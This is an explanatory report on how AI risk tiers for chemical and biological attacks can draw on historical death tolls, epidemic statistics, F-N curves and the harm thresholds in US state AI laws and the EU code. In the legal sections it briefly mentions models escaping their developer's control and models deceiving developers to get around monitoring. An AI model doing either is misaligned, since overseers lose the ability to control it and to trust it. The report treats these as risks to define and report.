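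The U.S. government (2013) put the death toll at 1,429, including at least 426 children. The medical charity MSF (2013) reported 355 deaths among about 3,600 patients who reached three hospitals in less than three hours. MSF supported the hospitals, but its own staff couldn't safely visit them. Human Rights Watch's researchers couldn't enter the area either and interviewed witnesses by video call. The organization wrote only that the attacks had killed hundreds of civilians.

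These figures don't contradict each other, since many victims would never have reached one of the three hospitals. But the American figure is four times the hospital figure, and readers can easily trust it too much because it is so exact. The U.S. government called it preliminary and expected it to change.

### What Aum Shinrikyo tried and what it achieved

States carried out, or almost certainly carried out, the attacks on Halabja and Ghouta. People who set AI tiers often worry more about small groups and individuals. Several of the biosecurity experts who spoke to The Irish Times mentioned Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that attacked the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and the Tokyo subway in 1995.

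Bleek describes Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme as the most extensive known outside a state (*Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*). Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) used key insiders' accounts to study how the cult tried to produce several chemical and biological agents and the difficulties it ran into (*Aum Shinrikyo*).

The cult caused far less harm than it intended. Its biological efforts failed repeatedly. Its sarin attack in Tokyo killed 13 people and injured thousands, according to The Irish Times. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives 14 deaths and counts only the 50 people with severe injuries. It estimates that the attack could have killed hundreds of people, and potentially thousands, if the cult had carried it out as first planned.

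Someone setting tiers could therefore rate the same attack by its realised toll of 13 or 14 deaths or by a projected toll tens or hundreds of times higher. The projection rests on a judgement about how a different attack would have gone. A projected-harm threshold needs this kind of estimate, and a critic can always object that the attack it describes never happened.

People also draw opposite lessons from the failures. Some conclude that these weapons must be very hard to use, since a determined organisation with its own weapons programme achieved so little. Others conclude that Aum came fairly close and would have succeeded with a little more competence. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the cult hadn't worked out how to carry out the release, which suggests that poor practical planning was part of its problem in Tokyo.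 Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, said that most tests of AI systems cover the design and production of a pathogen, and that the operational side is less well understood. If the second view is right, an AI system that doesn't do especially well on those tests could still help a group like Aum overcome some of the problems that limited its results.

Bleek adds that repeated failure did not deter the cult. This makes its failures less reassuring, because persistence can make up for a low rate of success. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, a group that makes ten attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the police may stop a group after its second attempt, or the group may learn from its mistakes and raise its chances above 5%.

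The attackers in Tokyo and Ghouta both used sarin, but Ghouta's death toll was between about 25 and 110 times as high, depending on which counts one compares. The choice of substance is therefore a poor guide to how many people an attack will kill. The attacker's resources and organisation matter a great deal, and so do the conditions in which people are attacked. Someone setting a tier for help to beginners shouldn't base its severity on Halabja or Ghouta unless they can explain how a beginner with an AI system would do what an army did.

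### Biological attacks and biological catastrophes

Known biological attacks by small groups have killed very few people. In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee religious movement deliberately infected people in Oregon with salmonella, a cause of food poisoning. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American media organisations and members of Congress, killing five people. According to Transformer, this is still the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to make and spread airborne biological weapons or anthrax, Aum's and the letters, and an average of two cases would be almost useless for setting tiers.

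The record also includes accidents, the best known of which is the 1979 release of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. It shows the harm that dangerous biological work can do to people living nearby, but it can't show how well an attacker would succeed, because nobody was trying to hit a target.

The disasters that killed millions were disease outbreaks with no known attacker. Smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520, after Europeans brought it to the Americas. The 1918 influenza and COVID-19 also killed millions. Smallpox was the subject of at least one deliberate plot, in 1763, when the British commander Jeffery Amherst planned to infect Native Americans with it. About a hundred died in the Ohio Country that year, but Transformer notes that it is unclear how many of them the plot killed and how many caught the disease in other outbreaks, so even a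 written plan to spread a contagious agent may not establish which deaths the attacker caused.

Pandemics have killed millions of people, and past attacks show that some people want to use disease as a weapon, but no known attack has been as deadly as a pandemic. Anyone who sets a tier for "an attack as deadly as a pandemic" therefore has to argue that one could happen, and that argument depends on why none has happened so far.

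Manheim argues that attacks are rare because most people don't want to commit terrorism. Transformer notes that attacks remain extremely rare even though the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology likewise says that people with the skills to carry out an attack don't necessarily want to. On this view, AI help would change little, because plenty of people already have the knowledge and don't misuse it.

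Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about a different group, people who want to kill on a large scale but lack the skill. If there are many of them, attacks have been rare because few people have both the intent and the ability, and an AI system that supplies the ability could raise the risk sharply. Both explanations fit the rarity of past attacks, so we can't use the disaster record to tell which is right. We need other evidence to estimate how many such people exist and how much an AI system would help them.

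### Confirmed and excess deaths from COVID-19

COVID-19 is a convenient reference disaster because almost every reader remembers it, and Anthropic uses it as one. Its death toll depends heavily on how deaths are counted. Confirmed deaths are those that health authorities have attributed to the disease, often because of a positive test. This count misses people who died without being tested, and it misses more of them where tests and doctors are scarce.

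Excess deaths are the deaths above the number expected without the pandemic. Suppose a country normally has 100,000 deaths a year but has 118,000 in a pandemic year, and doctors confirm that the disease caused 8,000 of them. The excess is 18,000, which is 10,000 more than the confirmed toll. The worldwide excess for COVID-19 is also much higher than the confirmed toll.

Excess deaths are usually the better guide to the full toll, but they depend on an estimate of how many people would have died anyway. In the example, lowering the expected number of deaths by 3%, from 100,000 to 97,000, would raise the excess by a sixth, from 18,000 to 21,000. Where officials don't register every death, researchers also have to estimate the actual number of deaths.

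The two measures also count different things. Excess deaths include people who died of something else because hospitals were full, and they subtract people who would have died in a normal year but didn't, for example because traffic fell. They therefore measure the effect of both the pandemic and society's response to it, while confirmed deaths cover only those attributed to the disease. Excess deaths make more sense for a tier based on the consequences of an attack, since people who die because a hospital is full are victims of the attack too.

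The Bhopal figures differ for a similar reason. The 5,295 deaths are those that officials accepted case by case, whereas the estimates of 15,000 or more are meant to include deaths that nobody could prove individually. Anyone who defines a threshold by either disaster should state which kind of count they are using and the period it covers. Otherwise two people could agree that a system might cause "another COVID-19" while having very different death tolls in mind.

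### Disputed origins

Scientists and governments still disagree about whether the virus that causes COVID-19 passed naturally from animals to people or escaped in an accident connected with research in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors first identified the disease. The evidence made public so far has not settled the question.

The 1977 influenza virus closely resembled strains that had circulated decades earlier, so many scientists suspect that it came from a stored sample, through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Nobody has proved either explanation or entirely ruled out a natural source.

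These disputes affect estimates of likelihood but not severity, since the same number of people died whatever the cause. A tier-setter who thinks human activity of this kind started both outbreaks will count two such pandemics in about fifty years, while one who thinks both were natural will count none. Neither view gives a reason to add a case to the list of known attacks.

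## Turning the disaster record into tier boundaries

Uncertain death tolls can still support a tier if its boundaries are further apart than the errors in the counts. A tier-setter can sort disasters onto a severity ladder, a series of levels that each start at a stated amount of harm. Koessler and colleagues note that a severity scale can use exact numbers, ranges such as 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, or words such as "severe". Ranges suit the disaster record best because nobody has an exact number for Bhopal or Halabja, and two readers can agree that a disaster was "severe" while imagining tolls that differ a hundredfold.

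No standard set of severity tiers exists. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises developers to map the likelihood of bad outcomes against their severity, but does not recommend a standardised severity scale.

### Building a severity ladder

Deaths are the usual unit. A death is easier to define than an injury, and historians have estimated deaths for disasters that happened thousands of years ago. But a death count omits survivors' injuries, even the loss of sight. It also gives every death the same weight, which not everyone accepts. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 policy document from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, says there are no generally agreed weights for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person, or for a death from a dreaded cause such as cancer.

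Counting injuries captures more of the harm, but the total depends on how severe an injury must be to count. Measuring harm in money allows deaths and property damage to be added together, but it requires putting a price on a life. Irreversibility matters too, since people can clean up a contaminated site but may never eliminate a pathogen that has become established in the human population. Irreversibility is hard to express as a number, so it works better as a reason to move an event up a tier than as a unit.

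Making each tier boundary about ten or a hundred times the one below avoids most of the ambiguity about where a disaster belongs, because death tolls tend to be off by a multiple. The lowest official figure for Bhopal is 2,660 and the highest published estimate is 30,000, about 11 times as many. If each tier were 5,000 deaths wide, Bhopal could belong to any of six tiers.

The ladder below has boundaries at 50, 1,000, 100,000 and 1 million deaths. Each level takes its name from its lower boundary, so the 1,000 level runs from 1,000 to 99,999 deaths.

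| Event | Deaths | Level by deaths | Effect of adding injuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax letters | 5 | Below 50 | None |
| Tokyo subway | 13 or 14 | Below 50 | 50 level with severe injuries only, 1,000 level with all injuries |
| Ghouta | 355 or 1,429 | 50 or 1,000 | 1,000 level on either count |
| Halabja | 3,200 to 7,000 | 1,000 | None |
| Bhopal | 2,660 to 30,000 | 1,000 | None without minor injuries, 100,000 level with them |
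| Smallpox among the Aztecs | 5 to 8 million | Million | None |
| 1918 influenza | 17 to 100 million | Million | None |
| COVID-19 | About 7 million confirmed, far more by excess deaths | Million | None |

The steps are uneven, with factors of 20, 100 and 10. Fifty is included because regulators already use it. The wide step above 1,000 keeps the range of death estimates for Bhopal in one level, where a boundary at 10,000 would have split it, but it also puts a disaster with 1,500 deaths in the same level as one with 90,000.

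Ghouta is the only event in the table whose level depends on which death count is used. It would make a bad reference disaster for a tier that starts at 1,000 deaths, because critics could argue that it never reached that tier. Halabja would be much safer, since every published estimate puts it in the same level. Estimates for the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 differ by millions of deaths, but they are all above 1 million, so the disagreement doesn't change either event's level.

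Measuring harm in dollars instead of deaths moves more events. At $10 million per death, the illustrative value in the earlier cost comparison, the ladder's boundaries become $500 million, $10 billion, $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Union Carbide's $470 million settlement would put Bhopal below the lowest boundary, alongside the anthrax letters, while Broughton's figure of more than $10 billion would return it to the 1,000 level. The result also depends on the value assigned to a life. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, values preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008, roughly $3 million at the time. At that value, ignoring inflation, the settlement is equivalent to about 150 deaths and Bhopal enters the 50 level. Settlements mostly reflect what one side could get the other to pay, so a tier with a financial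 boundary should specify economic losses rather than compensation.

A tier-setter could also measure deaths as a share of the people alive at the time. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) does this for 72 epidemics since 429 BC. The Plague of Athens killed about 88,000 people, which puts it in the 1,000 level, but the same share of today's world population would be about 13 million, two levels higher. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) questions scaling that toll by world population when the plague struck Greece. Absolute deaths are simpler for a tier about future attacks and avoid this problem.

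### A few epidemics account for most deaths

Sorting Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics into the tiers shows how unevenly deaths are distributed among them. Their list includes only events with at least about 1,000 deaths, and its COVID-19 figure of about 133,500 deaths is from April 2020.

| Level | Epidemics | Total deaths | Share of all deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 37 | 0.7 million | 0.2% |
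| 100,000 | 17 | 4.5 million | 1.3% |
| Million | 18 | 346 million | 98.5% |

Four events (the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the 1918 influenza and HIV/AIDS) account for about 82% of the deaths. The distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. The mean toll is 4.9 million (about 3 million without the Black Death) and the median is 76,000, so "as deadly as a typical epidemic" could mean either the million level or the 1,000 level.

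Cirillo and Taleb argue that the tail follows a power law, which has the form

P(toll of at least x) = (u / x)^α

where u is the toll at which the tail starts and α determines how quickly larger events become rarer. When Corral fitted this formula to epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths, he got an α of 0.34. An epidemic that kills ten times as many people is then about 45% as likely, because 10^−0.34 is about 0.45. If α were 2, it would be only 1% as likely.

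When α is 1 or less, the formula has an infinite mean, because tolls grow at least as fast as their probabilities fall. But a disease can't kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb transform the data to make the world population an upper limit, estimate the tail and convert the result back into deaths. They get a mean of 7 million, compared with 4.9 million from averaging the list. The simple average is lower because a short record is unlikely to contain the worst events that could happen. Their conclusion about the tail held when they randomly changed every toll by up to 20%, and when they removed up to seven events.

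Corral replied first in a short note, *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), and then in the longer paper. He showed that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve, fits the data equally well. The log-normal also has a heavy tail, but its mean is finite. A standard test favoured the simpler power law only for the 21 largest epidemics. Even that is weak evidence, because the test also favoured a power law for the largest events in log-normal data that Corral simulated.

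Corral calculated the expected final toll of an epidemic that has already killed 1 million people. Averaging the 18 past epidemics that reached that toll gives 21 million, the log-normal curve gives 109 million, and a power law with α below 1 gives infinity. He presents the calculation as a mathematical exercise. It shows that the estimate can depend more on the choice of curve than on the data.

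The data also have large gaps. The only event listed between 735 and 1485 is the Black Death, and Corral names ten years in which Spain had epidemics that killed more than 10,000 people but aren't included. Removing events at random, as Cirillo and Taleb did, can't correct for events that were never on the list.

The dispute matters less for tiers than for statistics, since Corral agrees that a log-normal tail can bring enormous risks. On either view, an average toll is a poor basis for a boundary, and the worst disaster on record shouldn't serve as an upper limit. Corral also points out that old epidemics have limited relevance to modern ones because medicine and public health have changed. Chemical releases don't spread from person to person, so there is no reason to assume their tolls have the same tail.

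### The rule of three

No deliberate release is known to have killed a million people, but this puts only a loose limit on the probability of such a release.

If the yearly probability of an event is p, the chance of 80 years without one is (1 − p)^80. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a quiet period is the solution to

(1 − p)^80 = 0.05

which is about 3.7%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After n years without an event, the upper limit on its yearly probability, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For the roughly 80 years since the Second World War, the rule gives 3/80, or 3.75%.

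This is an upper limit, not an estimate, and a probability of zero would fit the record even better. But if the true annual probability were 3.75%, the chance of at least one such attack in the next ten years would be about 32%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 years without such an attack.

The disputed pandemics could raise the upper limit if the tier-setter counts any pandemic that human activity started, including by accident. If either the 1977 influenza or COVID-19 started this way, but not both, there has been one event in 80 years and the upper limit is about 6%. If both did, the limit is about 8%.

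The rule assumes that the yearly probability has stayed constant, that each year is independent of the others and that people would have noticed an event. The constant rate is the hardest of these to defend. If AI systems changed the danger three years ago, only those three years are evidence about the present rate, and the exact formula then gives an upper limit of 63%, which is too high to be useful. The rate may instead have fallen, since large state weapons programmes may have made parts of the Cold War more dangerous than today.

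### Frequency and severity together

A severity ladder does not specify how often a society will accept an event at each level. Engineers often combine severity and frequency in an F-N curve, which shows the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people.

Limits on each person's risk don't distinguish frequent small accidents from rare disasters. If everyone in a country of 60 million faces a one-in-a-million risk of death each year, the expected toll is 60 deaths a year. That could mean 60 accidents a year that each kill one person, or one disaster every thousand years that kills 60,000. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but the F-N curves would be very different.

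HSE uses such curves to set a limit for major industrial sites. It proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from a political judgement about Canvey Island, an area on the Thames where people lived near several hazardous installations. Parliament discussed the danger, and ministers decided that it was just tolerable after improvements.

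To extend the limit to other death tolls, someone has to choose the slope of the line. HSE's guidance for inspectors assumes a slope of −1 on a chart with logarithmic scales, which means that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. In symbols, F = 0.01/N. Applied to the severity ladder, the line gives these limits:

| Deaths | Highest tolerable frequency per year |
| --- | --- |
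| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million |

A steeper line would build in an aversion to large disasters, giving them more weight than their death tolls alone would. The guidance mentions research that questions whether the formula should include this aversion.

The lower rows go far beyond the accidents that HSE had in mind, but they show how strict an industrial standard would be. The invented AI assistant introduced at the start adds 0.2 percentage points, or 1 in 500, to the yearly probability of an attack that kills about 2,000 people. HSE's line allows 1 in 200,000 at that toll, so the assistant exceeds it by a factor of 400. The assistant still met its own risk threshold, which was 500 times looser than HSE's line at 1,000 deaths.

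Natural epidemics don't come close to meeting the standard either. Cirillo and Taleb list five epidemics that began after 1900 and killed at least a million people. COVID-19 makes six, or about one every 20 years. A regulator could reasonably hold companies to a stricter standard than this natural rate, but the comparison suggests that better defences against natural pandemics could save many lives whatever happens with AI.

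The historical record can't show that a danger meets such a limit. Eighty years without an event are compatible with a yearly probability of 3.75%, which is almost four million times the limit for a million deaths. An estimate that low has to come from a model of how an attack could happen, which makes it uncertain.

HSE's limit also applies to one industrial activity at a time. If a thousand sites were each at the limit, the country could expect an accident with 50 or more deaths every five years. An AI tier based on an F-N curve would have to specify whether the limit covers a single model, all of a developer's models or the whole industry. Even for chemical plants, HSE treats the numbers as guidelines, and the guidance for inspectors states that HSE's policy was not to enforce risk reductions based on societal risk alone.

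### Applying accident criteria to attacks

HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crowd crush in a stadium. A deliberate attack differs even more, because somebody is trying to cause the deaths.

Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that F-N curves and similar methods suit random hazards such as earthquakes, but not attackers who learn and choose. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they seem too unlikely to work. The attacker then chooses the third, so acting on the ranking has made it inaccurate.

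Secrecy does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill 1 million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on B and cut its death toll to 100,000, or split the budget between the plans and cut the toll of either to 200,000. A conventional analyst would predict that the attacker will choose B and recommend concentrating on it.

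But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and the attacker uses A if it won't. Concentrating on B now saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. The defender's probabilities were correct given what the defender knew, but they led to the wrong decision because the attacker knew more by the time of the attack. This is a particular problem for AI tiers, since the attacker may use an AI system to find out whether B will work. Brown and Cox suggest considering a range of possible probabilities and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

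In *Hardly Existential*, Mueller and Stewart (2010) are more willing to apply ordinary risk criteria to terrorism. They compare it with other hazards to human life and conclude that the risk in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia is low enough to be "acceptable". Part of their case is that would-be attackers are few and mostly inept. They describe one plotter who was trained in explosives in Pakistan and allegedly tried and failed for most of a year to make the bomb he had learned about.

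Mueller and Stewart usefully correct the habit of judging every threat by its worst imaginable outcome, but their conclusion applies to "present conditions" in 2010. Attackers' ineptitude is reassuring only while they can't get good help. Cirillo and Taleb would also object to extending this reasoning to contagious agents, because they consider it a serious error to compare epidemics with hazards such as car accidents, whose yearly tolls vary little. Mueller and Stewart's approach seems reasonable for conventional bombings but much weaker for an attack that could start a pandemic.

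Estimates of how often attacks will happen vary far more than estimates of how many people they would kill. Downes and Hobbs (2017) found that published estimates of the likelihood of nuclear terrorism differ by up to a factor of a billion, whereas the published death tolls for Bhopal differ by a factor of 11. *Danger Zone*, a primer on terrorism risk from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, describes existing methods as fragmented in theory and practice, and proposes combining analysts' initial judgements with new observations as they arrive.

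People setting tiers can therefore use the severity axis of an F-N curve with some confidence. The frequency axis is useful mainly for stating how much risk would be too much and for making the assumptions behind a capability threshold explicit. No one can estimate an attack's actual frequency nearly precisely enough to claim that it is below 1 in 100,000 per year.

### COVID-19 as a reference disaster

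COVID-19 is a useful reference for the top tier because it is familiar, affected every part of the world, and belongs in the million level on any serious count. The World Health Organization has recorded about 7 million confirmed deaths and estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone.

COVID-19's death toll depended on how people responded. Without vaccines and distancing, the same virus would have killed many more people, and a faster response would have saved some of those who died. "As deadly as COVID-19" could therefore describe an agent similar to the virus or an attack with a similar final toll. A far more dangerous agent might cause fewer deaths than COVID-19 if a vaccine were ready within weeks, and an analyst who counted on that vaccine would place the agent in a lower tier. It is safer for analysts to state what response they assume, and to assume one no better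 than the world managed in 2020 unless there is good evidence of improvement.

The pandemic's level also became clear only as deaths accumulated. Cirillo and Taleb's April 2020 figure of 133,500 deaths would have put COVID-19 in the 100,000 level. By the time Corral submitted his longer reply later that year, the toll had reached about a million. Anyone who waited for the million level before acting would have missed most of the pandemic's first year.

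A bigger problem is that a joint tier for chemical and biological weapons, if set at the level of COVID-19, may cover only biological weapons in practice. The highest estimate for the Halabja chemical attack is 7,000 deaths, a thousandth of the confirmed toll of COVID-19. Published estimates for Bhopal, an industrial accident, go no higher than 30,000 deaths. No known chemical attack has killed close to a million people, and the amount released limits how many people a chemical can reach.

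One solution is a lower boundary for both chemical and biological attacks. At 1,000 deaths, the tier would include chemical attacks like Halabja, but also many biological scenarios far less serious than a pandemic, so the strictest safeguards would apply much more often. Separate boundaries seem better. A tier-setter could use Halabja as the reference for chemical attacks and COVID-19 for contagious agents. Biological agents that don't spread between people fit more naturally under the chemical boundary, because their severity resembles that of chemicals.

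### Definitions of global catastrophic biological risk

The million level has no upper boundary. It includes the Hong Kong influenza of 1968, with about 1 million deaths on Cirillo and Taleb's list, and the Black Death, with 137.5 million, and it would also include an event that killed most of humanity. Researchers who study the worst of these possibilities call them global catastrophic biological risks, but they don't all use the same threshold.

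In 2017, Schoch-Spana and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed a working definition of global catastrophic biological risks, covering natural, accidental and deliberate biological events that could lead to a sudden, extraordinary and widespread disaster beyond the collective ability of governments and the private sector to control. A 2022 US law defines global catastrophic risk more broadly, as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale. Neither definition includes a death toll or other numerical threshold.

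In their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which covers catastrophes of every kind, Bostrom and Ćirković gave rough figures for what counts as a global catastrophe. An event that caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses would qualify, and one that caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses would not. They left the wide range in between undecided.

COVID-19's 7 million confirmed deaths fall in Bostrom and Ćirković's undecided range, but the estimate of 15 million excess deaths qualifies. The counting method therefore matters under their definition, though it made no difference on the ladder. Under the Johns Hopkins definition, people could disagree about whether vaccines that arrived after about a year brought the disease under control or came too late to count.

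A number gives evaluators a clear boundary and is easier to check, but only a definition based on control takes the response into account. A tier above COVID-19 could combine the two, for example by requiring a projected toll of at least 50 million deaths despite existing vaccines, treatments and public-health measures.

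## Harm figures and capability tiers in law

State laws in California, New York and Illinois set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, far below the toll of a pandemic. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it was the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union relies on capability tiers and doesn't specify a death toll.

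### What California counts as catastrophic

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

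Under this definition, a weapons risk must therefore meet both a projected-harm threshold and a capability threshold. Beginner-level advice doesn't qualify however many people the attack could kill, and neither does expert-level help with a weapon that could harm only 20 people and do little damage. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill, legislators started with a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" and then folded it into the definition of catastrophic risk.

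The risk only has to be foreseeable, so the law can apply before anyone has died. But the law doesn't give a probability at which a risk becomes "material". The hypothetical assistant adds a yearly risk of 1 in 500, and lawyers could disagree about whether that is material. They would also have to decide whether the assistant's help is expert-level, and tripling a beginner's chance of success doesn't settle that.

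The law leaves open some questions about how to count toward the figure of 50. Deaths and serious injuries go into the same total, so an attack like the one on the Tokyo subway would qualify, even though it killed far fewer than 50 people. But the law's list of definitions doesn't include "serious injury" or "incident". The Bhopal awards showed how much a casualty count can depend on where officials draw the line for serious injury. The meaning of "incident" matters too. If an attacker made five releases in a month and each seriously injured 20 people, the total would be 100 if the releases counted as one incident, but none would reach 50 if they were counted separately.

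Harm to people and damage to property are alternative thresholds and are not added together, so an attack with 40 casualties and $900 million in damage meets neither. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per casualty, twice the illustrative value per death in the earlier cost comparison, although legislators may not have intended to set a dollar value per casualty.

SB 53 also sets its own baseline for uplift. It excludes risks from information that people can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, which is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot, to show that its model's answer adds nothing. This keeps new models from shifting the baseline. The exclusion covers only information, though, and it's harder to apply when a model works out why a particular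 user's experiment failed, because a textbook might explain the principles without containing that answer.

### What follows from the definition

SB 53 defines how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but lets each company choose which capabilities it thinks could lead to that harm. The law covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they apply protections based on their assessments. The thresholds may have several tiers. The law doesn't automatically require any particular safeguard for a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

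Anterola and colleagues write that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, which slightly overstates the requirement. Companies must keep the commitments they make in their own frameworks, but the laws don't specify how much protection they must commit to. A specialised biological design tool could also give dangerous help and still fall outside the laws because it isn't general-purpose or was trained with less compute than the laws' threshold.

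California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, without giving a number. The next year, SB 53 replaced "mass casualties" with a figure that people can check and dropped the ban on release.

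### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) gives the RAISE Act's current definition, which uses California's figures of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, and the same condition about expert-level help with weapons. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Older summaries, such as the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, describe the version legislators passed in 2025, which defined critical harm as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

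The change from 100 to 50 broadened the definition, but the law became less strict overall, so comparing the two versions by their harm figures alone would be misleading. The 2025 version would have prohibited companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the final version has no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which a company becomes a "large frontier developer".

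Illinois adopted the same definition in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, uses the older figure of 100 people, so it's important to check which of the two a commentator means.

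The Illinois law requires more outside checking than California's. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor access to unredacted documents, and publish a summary of the findings. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with its legal duties, including following its own framework. A developer whose capability thresholds are too high could still pass if it applies them faithfully.

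The three states also differ in how easily they can revisit the figure of 50. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it isn't required to do so for "catastrophic risk". The New York and Illinois agencies must publish yearly reports, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively, that can recommend changes to any part of their laws.

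### Capability tiers in the EU code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines by the models' high-impact capabilities and the scale of their possible effects, without specifying a number of deaths. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, requires every signatory to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others.

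For these risks, a signatory must define tiers in terms of model capabilities. It may also include the model's propensities (how it tends to behave), estimates of risk or other suitable measures. For example, a company could define a tier as "can guide a science graduate through most of the process, and adds more than ten expected deaths per year", but it couldn't use the expected deaths alone. Unlike a European tier, a state-law definition must include harm.

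The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a non-profit's comparison of company safety frameworks, summarises the same measure as a requirement for "thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". The two descriptions are compatible, although this one sounds like a risk threshold, because a signatory uses capabilities to sort models into tiers and then decides whether the risk in each tier is acceptable.

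CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose how much risk they will accept, but must set their criteria in advance so they can't loosen them just before a release. They are supposed to release a model only when all its systemic risks are acceptable. This ties the European tiers directly to the release decision, unlike the American definitions. But two signatories can accept very different amounts of risk, while every large developer in California has to consider the same 50-casualty threshold.

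### Reporting harm after it happens

Realised harm matters in all of these regimes after an incident. The three state laws define "critical safety incident" in the same way. The term includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury that results when someone steals or tampers with a model's weights or when the developer loses control of the model. One kind of incident requires no injury. A developer must report that a model deceived it to get around monitoring if the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

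Under California's SB 53, stealing the weights of a highly capable model isn't a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt. Legislators narrowed the bill in this direction on purpose, since the committee analysis lists a change that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". If a model gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon that doesn't work, the developer may also have nothing to report, even though the case would be excellent evidence of what the model can do. By contrast, the Seveso rules for chemical plants cover near misses.

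The wording is also unclear about attacks that cause less harm than expected. Suppose a model helps someone release a contagious agent that could kill thousands, and five people have died so far. On one reading, the catastrophic risk has already materialised and caused harm, so the developer must report it. On another, a risk of more than 50 casualties hasn't materialised until there are more than 50 casualties, which could be weeks later. The first reading is much more useful to public-health authorities, and a cautious developer would follow it.

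California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The New York period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it has, according to the Assembly's text of the amendment in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury from an incident must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

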